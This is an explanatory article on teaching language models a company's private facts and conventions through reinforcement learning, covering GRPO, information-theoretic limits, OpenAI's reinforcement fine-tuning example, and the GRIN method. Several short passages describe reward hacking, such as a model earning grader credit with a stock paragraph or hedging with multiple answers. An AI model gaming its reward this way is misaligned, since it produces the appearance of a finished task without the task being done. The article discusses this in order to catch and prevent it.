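# Teaching language models a company's facts and conventions by reinforcement learning

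## How reinforcement learning changes a model, and why an unseen fact is hard to reward

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining, where it learns most of what it can state about the world, trains it to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of mostly public text. Post-training then uses far less data to shape how the model answers. Reinforcement learning is a post-training method in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

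Companies want models that also know their private facts, conventions and workflows, which the pretraining text does not contain. How well reinforcement learning can teach this material depends a good deal on whether it is a fact, a convention or a workflow.

Suppose staff at a drug manufacturer write "QRL" for "quarantine release log". This is an arbitrary fact, so a model that has never seen the expansion can't deduce it from the letters and can only guess. A convention is a rule about the form of an output, such as a date format or the order of headings in an incident report. Models already write dates in several formats, so they will sometimes follow the company's rule by chance. A workflow is a sequence of actions, such as checking a particular database, releasing a batch and then getting a particular person to sign. Each step tends to resemble something publicly documented, even when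 the whole sequence does not.

### Where private material can go

The simplest place to put a company's facts is the prompt. If someone pastes in a glossary that defines QRL as "quarantine release log" above the question, the model can use the definition without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). But the company pays for the glossary's tokens on every request, and a large glossary may not fit.

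Retrieval gets around the size problem by putting only the relevant passages from the company's documents into the prompt. Either a search system finds them or the model calls the search tool itself. Reinforcement learning can train a model to search. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter model that learned to use a search tool this way. In the best run, its average exact-match score on seven question-answering benchmarks, six of which it had never trained on, rose from 0.092 to 0.352. The facts stayed in the searchable text, so when an expansion changes, a company using this method can edit the document without retraining the model.

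The remaining place to put a company's facts and conventions is the model's weights, and there are three main ways to do it. Mid-training, also called continued pretraining, is more next-token prediction on domain documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers word by word. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers without supplying examples. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied all three to one model in *DeepSeekMath*. They trained an existing 7-billion-parameter code model on 500 billion more tokens, over half of them from mathematical web pages, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions. The last stage raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

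SFT and mid-training are usually off-policy: the training text comes from somewhere other than the model in its current state. Reinforcement learning of the kind discussed here is on-policy, since the model trains on text it has just generated. For private facts the difference is decisive. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the SFT loss for a question $x$ and a supplied answer $y$ in the standard form

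$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y_t$ the answer's $t$-th token. If $y$ is "quarantine release log", every step of training pushes up the probability of those words, however unlikely the model found them beforehand. Somebody typed the answer in. In on-policy training the model has to produce the words itself before anything can reward them.

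### The training loop

One step of reinforcement learning runs as follows.

1. The trainer draws a prompt, such as "What does QRL stand for at this company?"
2. The model generates several rollouts. A rollout is one complete answer, or for an agent one complete sequence of actions.
3. A grader, which may be a short program or another language model, gives each rollout a number, the reward. Here it is 1 for the right expansion and 0 for anything else.
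4. An update changes the weights so that rollouts with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards less so. The loop then starts again with the changed model.

"High" needs a yardstick. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method that Shao and colleagues introduced, takes it from the other rollouts of the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

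$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, including polite opening words that didn't affect the result. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how much one batch can change the model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question.

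The GRPO objective in both DeepSeek papers contains a second term, the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from it. A model trained only to maximise reward can drift into strange text that the grader happens to score highly. The penalty discourages this by lowering the objective as the model diverges from the reference.

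One might suspect the penalty of keeping rare facts out. It doesn't, and the mathematics shows why. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives the best possible model under the penalty:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. With a reward of 1 the factor is $e^{25}$, about 70 billion, so an expansion that starts at 1 in 10,000 would end up practically certain. The ideal solution knows the acronym. Training, however, can only move towards that solution by way of answers the model actually samples. (An answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero even in the ideal solution.)

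Many recent recipes leave the penalty out. Lambert cites those for the models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and his own team's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. When his team tried a small penalty, it made training collapses milder but also lowered the reward.

### One acronym, sixteen rollouts

Suppose the model gives "quarantine release log" a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is its base success rate, the share of rollouts that earn reward before training begins. The rest of the probability goes to "quality review list" and thousands of other guesses. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is

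$$1 - 0.9999^{16} \approx 0.16\%,$$

or about one group in 625. In the other 624 every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. A KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model back towards the reference, but nothing in the update concerns the acronym.

The model also learns nothing from its sixteen wrong guesses. GRPO doesn't rule out wrong answers one by one; it compares rollouts within a group, and here none did better than the rest.

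In the one group in 625 that contains a success, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, about 3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, divides by the sample standard deviation instead, which would give 3.75 and −0.25. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does not divide at all, which leaves 0.94 and −0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions that nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all pass, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the biases of GRPO. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model, but only one group in 625 contains one.

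By Koyluoglu's general formula, a group of $G$ attempts at a prompt with success rate $p$ has identical rewards, and so contributes nothing, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Such groups are common even on ordinary material. When an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model tried each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times, it got all eight right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of them.

A popular remedy is to throw such groups away and sample more. *DAPO* (2025) calls this dynamic sampling: generation continues until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out the price. The expected number of rollouts before one prompt has produced both a success and a failure is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$. Applied to several base success rates, the two formulas give:

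| Base success rate | Groups of 16 with mixed rewards | Rollouts expected before the first mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | about 100 |
| 1 in 8 | 88% | about 8 |
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | 3 |

Larger groups help little at the top of that table. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that, on the hardest of a set of visual Sudoku puzzles, a model that had only been through SFT failed every rollout in 99.7% of groups. Making the groups four times larger lowered that figure by half a percentage point. Koyluoglu's own method samples the prompts it predicts will give mixed results. This saves a lot of computation on mathematics, but the method has the same limit: "No sampler can create a gradient on a prompt with p = 0."

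Raising the success rate does work. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls problems with almost no success the "dead zone", and moves some of them out of it by giving the model the first part of a correct solution. In mathematics, the model still has substantial work to do after that hint. For an acronym, the first part of the solution is "quarantine release", which already contains most of the fact the model was supposed to learn.

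The same thing happens, less visibly, if the prompt lists eight candidate expansions with the right one among them. A model that picks at random succeeds one time in eight, so about 88% of groups contain a success and training can begin. But the prompt supplied the words "quarantine release log", and the reward only singled them out from seven others. The update raises their probability after a prompt that contains the list, so whether the model would expand QRL correctly without the list has to be tested separately.

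OpenAI tells customers of its fine-tuning service that a model must already succeed sometimes. Some researchers go further and supply the answer itself during training.

### Buried facts and absent ones

Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a pass/fail reward on plain factual questions, and told them to answer without reasoning first. They removed every test question about a fact in the training set, yet accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%. SFT on the same data left it at 29.5%. Repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own correct answers, which is on-policy but never penalises a wrong one, brought it to 36.7%.

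Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each training question. Questions with no correct answer among those samples made up only about 18% of the data, yet training on them alone surprisingly recovered about 83% of the full gain. Some of the correct answers did eventually appear over many rollouts, and the reward then made them more likely.

If the right expansion of QRL had a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would be missing from 128 samples almost 99% of the time, so QRL would look just like one of these questions. But its probability is low for a different reason. Yang and colleagues asked about public facts that the models had probably seen in pretraining but could not reliably recall. Even before reinforcement learning, the models could usually give the answers it later unlocked if they had 256 tries per question. The researchers conclude that training moved probability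 towards answers the models could already produce and did not add new ones. Shao and colleagues had seen much the same in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the right answer won a majority vote among samples more often but was no more likely to appear among them. Better recall of this sort carries over to other half-remembered facts, but not to an acronym that was never in the pretraining text. Training could still amplify a correct guess at QRL, but the model would first have to make that guess by chance.

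In the same study, no training method gave a meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set of factual questions on which the untrained models scored between 3.6% and 5.4%. The grader also affected the results. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21.4% to 34.1% when a language model judged answers by meaning, but only to 25.1% when the grader required an exact match. A strict grader by itself lowers the success rate, so a company whose grader rejects a paraphrase such as "the log for quarantine releases" makes the fact harder to teach.

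### Bits per episode

The same difficulty can be put in terms of information. The best-known version is in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a post from September 2025. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way of fine-tuning. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

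Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant, and the rank $r$ is the smaller dimension of the matrices, which determines how much the adapter can store. In the lab's experiments, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning in supervised learning once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, but matched it in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, therefore recommends rank 256 for SFT and between 1 and 32 for reinforcement learning.

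Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information to store. In each episode (a rollout and its final reward), the update is the product of the direction in weight space that would make the rollout more probable and the advantage, a single number. The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so the update cannot carry more information about the grader than the advantage does. For a pass/fail reward, this is at most one bit, however long the rollout. The lab's MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. The bound assumes one reward at the end of the episode, and methods that reward the model token by token can exceed this limit.

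*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the useful information from $k$ rollouts at $k \cdot H(R)$, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With a pass-or-fail reward, a rollout provides at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing what QRL stands for, the entropy is about 0.0015 bits. Seeing the expansion written down provides $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13.3 bits. Matching that would take at least 9,000 rollouts, which is close to the 10,000 in the table.

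A glossary of 2,000 such acronyms would take roughly 20 million rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's reasoning model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used 5.3 million in its entire training. Each glossary rollout would take far less computation, though, because an acronym takes a handful of tokens and R1-Zero's rollouts could run to 65,536. The hard part is getting the glossary into the model, which has ample room to store it. The glossary is about 27,000 bits, and Thinking Machines Lab cites work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, even a rank-1 adapter could hold the glossary a couple of hundred times over.

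*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a small experiment that tests the argument directly. In 60 training runs, a small neural network had to memorise one number between 1 and $N$. When the network was given the number, it learned it in 2 episodes for every value of $N$. With only a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for $N = 10$, 129 for $N = 100$ and 599 for $N = 500$, which is close to the proportional growth expected from pure guessing. A third version, which rewarded the network for getting closer to the number, took 7,004 episodes at $N = 10$ and did not finish within the 10,000 allowed at the larger sizes. The author attributes this to the network settling on answers that earned partial credit.

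These were tiny networks, very different from a language model. The author also tried the test with a billion-parameter model, but only 3 of 120 runs converged. None of those three used supervised learning, so that attempt provides little evidence about either method. The small-network result is best read as a check that the counting argument holds when nothing else interferes.

Reinforcement learning works well on mathematics and code even though it takes in so little information. Morris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while adjusting just 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it to 83%. The size of these gains is somewhat uncertain because the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from earlier work. The gap between the two methods is less in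 doubt. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that SFT has to absorb every detail of an example answer, relevant or not, while a reward reflects only what made the answer succeed.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, develops this into a general account. It argues that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information, but that all of them concern the task, which is enough when the model needs only a small change. On this view, mid-training before reinforcement learning gets the model to succeed occasionally and reduces how much it still has to change.

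This account fits the different kinds of private material fairly well. A date format the model already uses one time in eight is three bits away. Many workflows may be closer than they look, if the model can already carry out most of the steps. An arbitrary expansion is thirteen bits away, and the model has no partial skill to build on. For a fact like that, somebody has to supply the words in mid-training, an SFT example or the prompt.

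### Forgetting and spillover

Any of these methods can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. One such change is forgetting, the loss of an ability the model had before the new training. Shao and colleagues measured it in a model of 1.3 billion parameters. After training on 400 billion tokens of code, the model solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. After a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, it solved 12.2%, exactly its score before the extra training on code. When they mixed the code and mathematics in a single stage, it scored 29.3%.

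Spillover is a trained behaviour appearing where it is not wanted. For example, QRL is also an old radio operators' code for "I am busy", but the drug company's model might explain quarantine logs when a radio amateur asks about the code. The model may still be able to give the radio meaning, and do so as soon as the user says "no, on the radio". If it can't give that meaning under any phrasing, it has forgotten it.

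Rerunning the old benchmarks and comparing scores can reveal forgetting, but finding spillover requires looking for the new behaviour in conversations very different from the training prompts. A programming benchmark, for example, will not detect that a model has begun to mention quarantine logs in small talk.

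## A company security policy taught through a grader: OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning

In May 2025 OpenAI began selling this kind of training to developers under the name reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). The customer supplied prompts and a grader, and OpenAI ran the training on o4-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. VentureBeat reported that a company could adapt the model to its products, internal terminology and processes, and that staff could then use it to look up "private, proprietary company knowledge".

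The worked example in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to the service, looks like a case of exactly that. OpenAI wants the model to answer the data security questions that a software company's customers tend to ask, using the internal security policy of a fictional company called Copernicus. But the policy, which is a few hundred words long, appears only in a grader's prompt, and the model never sees it during training.

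### One question, two graders

Each training item contains a question, plus a reference label and a reference explanation that only the graders see. In one item, the question is "Do you have a dedicated security team?", the label is "yes", and the explanation is "A dedicated security team follows strict protocols for handling incidents." The model receives only the question and has to reply with two fields: a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation based on the policy.

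The first grader checks whether the label matches the reference exactly, and returns 1 or 0. The second is another language model, GPT-4o. Its prompt contains the whole policy, both explanations (the reference and the model's own) and a rubric with five scores from 0 to 1. An explanation that agrees fully with the policy gets 1, one with minor omissions gets 0.75, and one that invents policy details gets 0. The two graders count equally, so with $s$ as GPT-4o's score the reward is

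$$r = 0.5 \cdot [\text{label matches}] + 0.5 \cdot s,$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

If GPT-4o keeps to the five listed scores, $r$ can take nine different values, so grading one answer gives the model at most $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2, bits of information. That is more than a pass/fail grader gives, but the model can learn the policy's contents only through $r$.

### What can pass from the grader to the weights

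The label is easy to learn this way. A model that picks evenly among the three labels is right a third of the time, so nearly every group of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures, and the update favours the right label. "Needs review" starts at a disadvantage because the model would have to come up with that exact phrase itself. The prompt doesn't list the three options, and OpenAI's output format for the example requires a label but accepts any text as one. A company could fix this by adding a sentence to the prompt that lists the labels.

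The explanation is harder. Another of the guide's questions is "Will our data be encrypted at rest?", and the reference explanation names AES-256, a widely used encryption standard. OpenAI puts this question in the test set, but suppose Copernicus trained on it. The fact would then reach the weights in four steps:

1. The model samples several explanations. Some say only that the data is encrypted, and some name AES-256, because so many public security pages do.
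2. GPT-4o compares each explanation with the policy and the reference, and tends to score the ones that name AES-256 higher.
3. Those rollouts get a positive advantage.
4. The update makes "AES-256" more likely after this question.

The model now gives Copernicus's encryption standard without having read the policy, but it came up with the standard itself and the grader only confirmed it. This works because the fictional policy is ordinary enough to guess. For example, Copernicus removes deleted content within 30 days, and 30 is about the first number anyone would try.

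If the policy gave 41 days instead, the model would try 30, 60 and 90, and GPT-4o would score each one 0 as an invented detail. A vaguer answer, such as "Copernicus deletes content after a set period", would score higher. In the grader's prompt, OpenAI scores two sample answers that are short on detail, one at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. If the right number earns 1 and a wrong one 0, naming a number scores better on average only when the model's chance of being right is higher than the vague answer's score, which these samples put between 25% and 75%. The model's chance of guessing 41 is far lower. Training would probably teach it to stop naming a period, after which it would hardly ever sample the right one. A vague answer is better for customers than a false one, but the model still wouldn't have learned the policy.

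The "needs review" items raise a different problem. One question is whether the firm has had outside security audits or penetration tests in the past year. The reference label is "needs review" because the policy lists SOC 2 compliance but does not explicitly mention audits or tests. SOC 2 is a security standard that involves an outside auditor, so a well-informed model might reasonably answer "yes". The reference label follows a stricter convention that counts only what the policy states outright. A model can learn such a convention from rewards, but applying it to a new question also requires the policy's contents. A model that has never read the policy can only learn to write the phrase "the policy does not explicitly mention".

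The guide's test questions would not show whether the model had learned any facts from the grader. The three training questions cover the security team, audits and certifications, while the three test questions cover encryption at rest, encryption in transit and multi-factor login. A model could learn every training answer and still have to guess on the test, helped only by the format and a sense of what software firms usually do.

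### OpenAI's own conditions

OpenAI sets several conditions for the method that the Copernicus example doesn't meet. One is that the model must already succeed some of the time. Another is that the task must be "guess-proof", since a lucky guess rewards the model for faulty reasoning.

For most tasks, a customer can follow both pieces of advice. A model that sometimes finds the right clause in a contract does so by skill, so the customer can make guessing harder without reducing the success rate to zero. But when the answer is an arbitrary private fact, every correct answer before training is a lucky guess, so making the task guess-proof leaves the model with no correct answers.

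A third condition is that qualified experts should agree on the answer when they have only the information the model has. I think this condition, read literally, settles the matter, because no expert could tell from the question alone whether Copernicus has a dedicated security team.

The obvious fix is to put the policy in the model's prompt too, since it is short enough. The experts could then agree, the model would sometimes succeed by reading the policy, and training could concentrate on the strict convention for "needs review". That would be a sensible use of RFT, but the model would get the facts from the prompt, not from training.

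OpenAI reports no result for the example. The guide includes a log from what it calls a real job, in which the average reward halfway through was 0.42 on the training questions and 0.68 on the validation questions. That job had a single grader whose prompts averaged 241 tokens. The Copernicus job has two graders, and GPT-4o's prompt is several times longer, so the log must come from another task.

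### Designing the grader

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a companion page, advises customers to use a smooth score instead of pass/fail, so that a slightly better answer earns a slightly higher score. This helps when answers can improve by degrees. For example, an explanation that covers two of three relevant points can earn partial credit, and the model can build on that. A retention period could also be scored by closeness, so that 60 days scores higher than 90 when the correct answer is 41. Encryption standards and product names have no such scale. Even for numbers, partial credit can hinder learning, as it did for the small network that had to memorise one.

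OpenAI also warns about skewed data. If one label is right most of the time, the model can simply learn to give that label. The example's own data has this flaw. In both the training set and the test set, two of the three labels are "yes" and none is "no", so a model that always answered "yes" would get two thirds of the labels right in each. A rising test score might mean no more than that. (OpenAI does describe these six items as illustrations only, and recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred.)

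The Copernicus grader leaves some room for reward hacking, where the model finds a way to score highly without doing the task well. GPT-4o's prompt contains two explanations and the policy, but not the customer's question or the model's label, so a stock paragraph of true statements about Copernicus might earn partial credit on many different questions. Separate graders score the label and the explanation, so there is also no extra penalty when the two contradict each other.

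Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a similar service, treats a large gap between training and validation rewards as a sign of reward hacking. This check will catch tricks that work only on the training questions but miss those that work on every question, because the same grader produces both rewards and they rise together. OpenAI tells customers to read a representative set of the model's answers before deploying it, which is slower but can catch both kinds of trick. It also recommends testing a model grader on sample answers before training starts and including examples of good, fair and poor answers in the grader's prompt.

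OpenAI screened each finished model for 13 categories of harmful content, such as harassment and advice on illegal acts, and blocked models that failed too often. This screening was not designed to detect whether a model had forgotten things it knew before training, or had started describing Copernicus's policy to people who asked about another firm.

### What customers reported

When OpenAI released the service, it published results from early customers, which VentureBeat summarised. The F1 score in the table below combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

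| Customer and task | Reported result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance: tax analysis | 39% improvement in accuracy | starting score not given |
| Ambience Healthcare: ICD-10 medical codes | 12 points higher | doctors |
| Harvey: extracting legal citations | F1 up 20% | starting score not given |
| Runloop: code for the Stripe payments API | 12% improvement | starting score not given |
| Milo: scheduling | 25 points more correct in complex cases | starting score not given |
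| SafetyKit: content moderation | F1 of 90% | 86% before |

Only SafetyKit's figures give the model's scores both before and after fine-tuning. Accordance's 39% gain could be large or modest, depending on the starting score.

Ambience Healthcare had four or more expert clinicians agree on the correct codes for each case, then compared its model with 18 board-certified physicians. It reports a 27% relative improvement over the physicians. If this figure and the 12 points describe the same comparison, the physicians scored about 44% and the model about 56%. This is good evidence that the model codes better than doctors, at least on these cases. But the comparison leaves out o4-mini before training, so we don't know how much of the model's lead came from RFT.

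Most of these tasks also rest on public rules. Tax law and ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes, are public, and Stripe publishes the documentation for its API (the commands other software uses to access its service). Pretraining probably included a great deal of text about all three, so the reward could improve the model's recall of the rules or its care in applying them, much as Yang and colleagues found with half-remembered facts.

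A second experiment on Stripe code supports the same conclusion. Rubrik's *Training an Expert Coding Agent with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training an open model on 10 prompts, using Runloop's test environments and a rival training service, Predibase, doubled the accuracy of the model's API calls. The source is a vendor's blog, but even if the result is accurate, 10 prompts can't cover much of a payments API, so most of the gain likely came from material the model had already read.

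Harvey's task differs again because the citations are in the documents the model receives. Moderation and scheduling come closest to private material, because a platform can write its own moderation policy and a scheduling product can have its own rules for conflicts and duplicates. OpenAI classes moderation as applying complex rules, and recommends RFT there when "the information provided" is nuanced or extensive. That suggests the model could read at least some of what it needed. None of the published figures separately measures whether a model learned private facts that it could have learned only from the reward.

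### Cost against supervised fine-tuning

RFT cost $100 per hour of training, plus the cost of the grader's tokens if the grader was an OpenAI model. *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, which Jesson wrote for TensorZero, compared RFT with SFT on three tasks. TensorZero sells related tools and uses the post to demonstrate them.

The first task was to extract the names of people, places and organisations from short texts. Jesson notes that success depended mostly on the expected format and its edge cases, which makes this a test of learning a convention. RFT on 10 examples improved o4-mini and cost $65.07, while SFT on the same examples cost $0.09. SFT on all 127 available examples cost $0.41 and gave better results than RFT, with a model that was 11 times cheaper to run.

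The second task, a benchmark of jobs in a computer terminal, gave the opposite result. RFT on two training conversations significantly improved o4-mini, for $168.57. SFT on either the same two conversations or the full set made its model worse than the baseline. The third task, customer service for a simulated shop, is probably the closest of the three to a company workflow. There, SFT did better than RFT, which made o4-mini worse.

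The comparison is seriously confounded because Jesson applied RFT to o4-mini but SFT to GPT-4.1 mini. The RFT runs also used far fewer examples than the several dozen that OpenAI recommends. But RFT cost between 100 and 700 times as much as SFT on equal data, a gap too large for these two problems to explain. SFT therefore looks like the sensible method to try first for a convention that a company can illustrate with a hundred correct examples.

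### The end of the service

OpenAI first announced RFT in December 2024, as TechRadar's *OpenAI's new AI Reinforcement Fine-Tuning could transform how scientists use its models* reported, and released it for o4-mini in May 2025. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding down all self-serve fine-tuning, including SFT. Organisations that had never used it lost access that day. On 2 July, OpenAI also removed access for those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI, the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027.

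Reinforcement fine-tuning effectively ended sooner, because o4-mini was the only model it supported. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a schedule of retirements, listed o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that on that day OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1, which were on the same list.

When OpenAI retires a base model, customers also lose the models they trained from it. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer asked whether this meant the money spent on a tuned model was wasted. Some of the work can be saved, because the prompts and grading rules can be used again to train another model. But the company has to teach the new model everything the old weights had learned, whereas a policy kept as a document needs no retraining when the model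 changes.

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for supplying coding agents with context and so has an interest in the same conclusion. The argument is still fairly convincing for this example, because a model that follows instructions well can apply the "needs review" convention from a one-sentence description, and the whole Copernicus policy fits in a prompt. It is weaker for a company with thousands of pages of procedures, which would also need retrieval.

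Other firms still sell reinforcement learning. In May 2026 Microsoft offered it for o4-mini, and for GPT-5 to selected customers. Amazon introduced it for its own Nova models in December 2025 and extended it in February 2026 to two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers write their own training loop and supply the data and rewards, while the lab runs the hardware. Together AI offers SFT or reinforcement learning on open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and promises customers that they will own the result (*Together Post-Training*).

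## Documents the model has never seen: reinforcement learning with a supplied answer

In OpenAI's Copernicus example, only the grader saw the policy, and the model had to guess what it said. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, instead put a correct answer among the model's own rollouts, so every group contains at least one success. They designed the method, GRIN (Golden-GRPO Injection), to teach a model documents it has never seen, and they name company-internal knowledge among its uses. GRIN works far better than reward alone, but the model learns the supplied answer by imitating it, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from reinforcement learning.

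### The three stages of GRIN

The model being trained writes all its own training material. Suppose the drug company has a document saying that QRL stands for "quarantine release log" and that the Leeds site has kept the log since taking it over in 2019.

Stage 1 is SFT. A program splits each document into sentences, the model turns each sentence into short question-answer pairs, and the model then trains to imitate the answers over five passes through the data. Afterwards the model may well answer "What does QRL stand for?" correctly, but it may still fail when someone words the question differently or asks for two facts at once.

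Stage 2 produces more varied questions. The prompt is a whole document followed by the marker that normally opens a user's turn, so the model continues with a question a user might ask. It then answers the question with the document still in the prompt, and Hou and colleagues call the result the golden answer. In their example, an altered document lists Apple on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker APL. The model writes a question asking for the ticker, and the golden answer recalls the listing in two sentences before giving APL.

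Some golden answers will be wrong. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Given the document, it answers about three quarters of simple questions correctly but only about a third of questions that need inference.

In stage 3, Golden-GRPO, the prompt no longer contains the document. The model generates eight rollouts for each question, and the trainer adds the golden answer as a ninth member of the group, so the group contains a success even when all eight rollouts fail.

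For a question $q$ with golden answer $y^\star$, the trainer maximises, token by token,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{A^\star \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid y^\star_{<t}, q)}_{\text{golden answer}} + \underbrace{\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, \varepsilon_l, \varepsilon_h)\, A_i\big)}_{\text{the model's own rollouts}}\Big].$$

$A^\star$ is the golden answer's advantage, and $A_i$ is rollout $i$'s advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the token's probability when the model wrote the rollout. The clipping limits are $\varepsilon_l$ and $\varepsilon_h$. The second term is ordinary GRPO. The first is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, multiplied by $A^\star$, so it can train the model even on words that the model would never have written.

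The reward has four parts:

- 0.5 for putting the final answer between the required tags;
- up to 0.5 for word overlap with the golden answer, measured by ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order;
- 1 for containing the key word or phrase exactly;
- a penalty of 0.25 for giving more than one tagged answer.

Hou and colleagues added the penalty after noticing that the model sometimes gave several answers when it was uncertain, which is a simple form of reward hacking.

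### Why importance weighting fails on new facts

Researchers had already added outside answers to GRPO groups. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method built for mathematics in which each group has seven rollouts and one worked solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. LUFFY beat earlier reinforcement learning methods by more than 6 points on average across six mathematics benchmarks.

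To learn from the outside solution, LUFFY uses importance weighting, the standard correction for text the model did not write itself. It multiplies each token's contribution by $\pi_\theta/\pi_\phi$, the token's probability under the model divided by its probability under the source, so text the model would rarely have produced counts for little. This is statistically sensible but works poorly for teaching a private fact, because a model that almost never writes "quarantine" after "QRL stands for" will learn almost nothing from being shown it.

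Yan and colleagues set $\pi_\phi$ to 1 for convenience, so the weight is simply the model's own probability $\pi$. The gradient becomes

$$A^\star \nabla \pi = A^\star\, \pi\, \nabla \log \pi,$$

which is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\pi$ (and by the advantage). For a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the pull is a ten-thousandth of what SFT would give.

Yan and colleagues had noticed this weakness themselves. They replaced $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi + 0.1)$, which shifts weight towards improbable tokens. Hou and colleagues leave this correction out of the formula they use to explain LUFFY's poor results. With it restored, the multipliers on the SFT gradient, before the advantage, are:

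| Token's current probability | Importance weighting alone | LUFFY with its correction | Golden-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |

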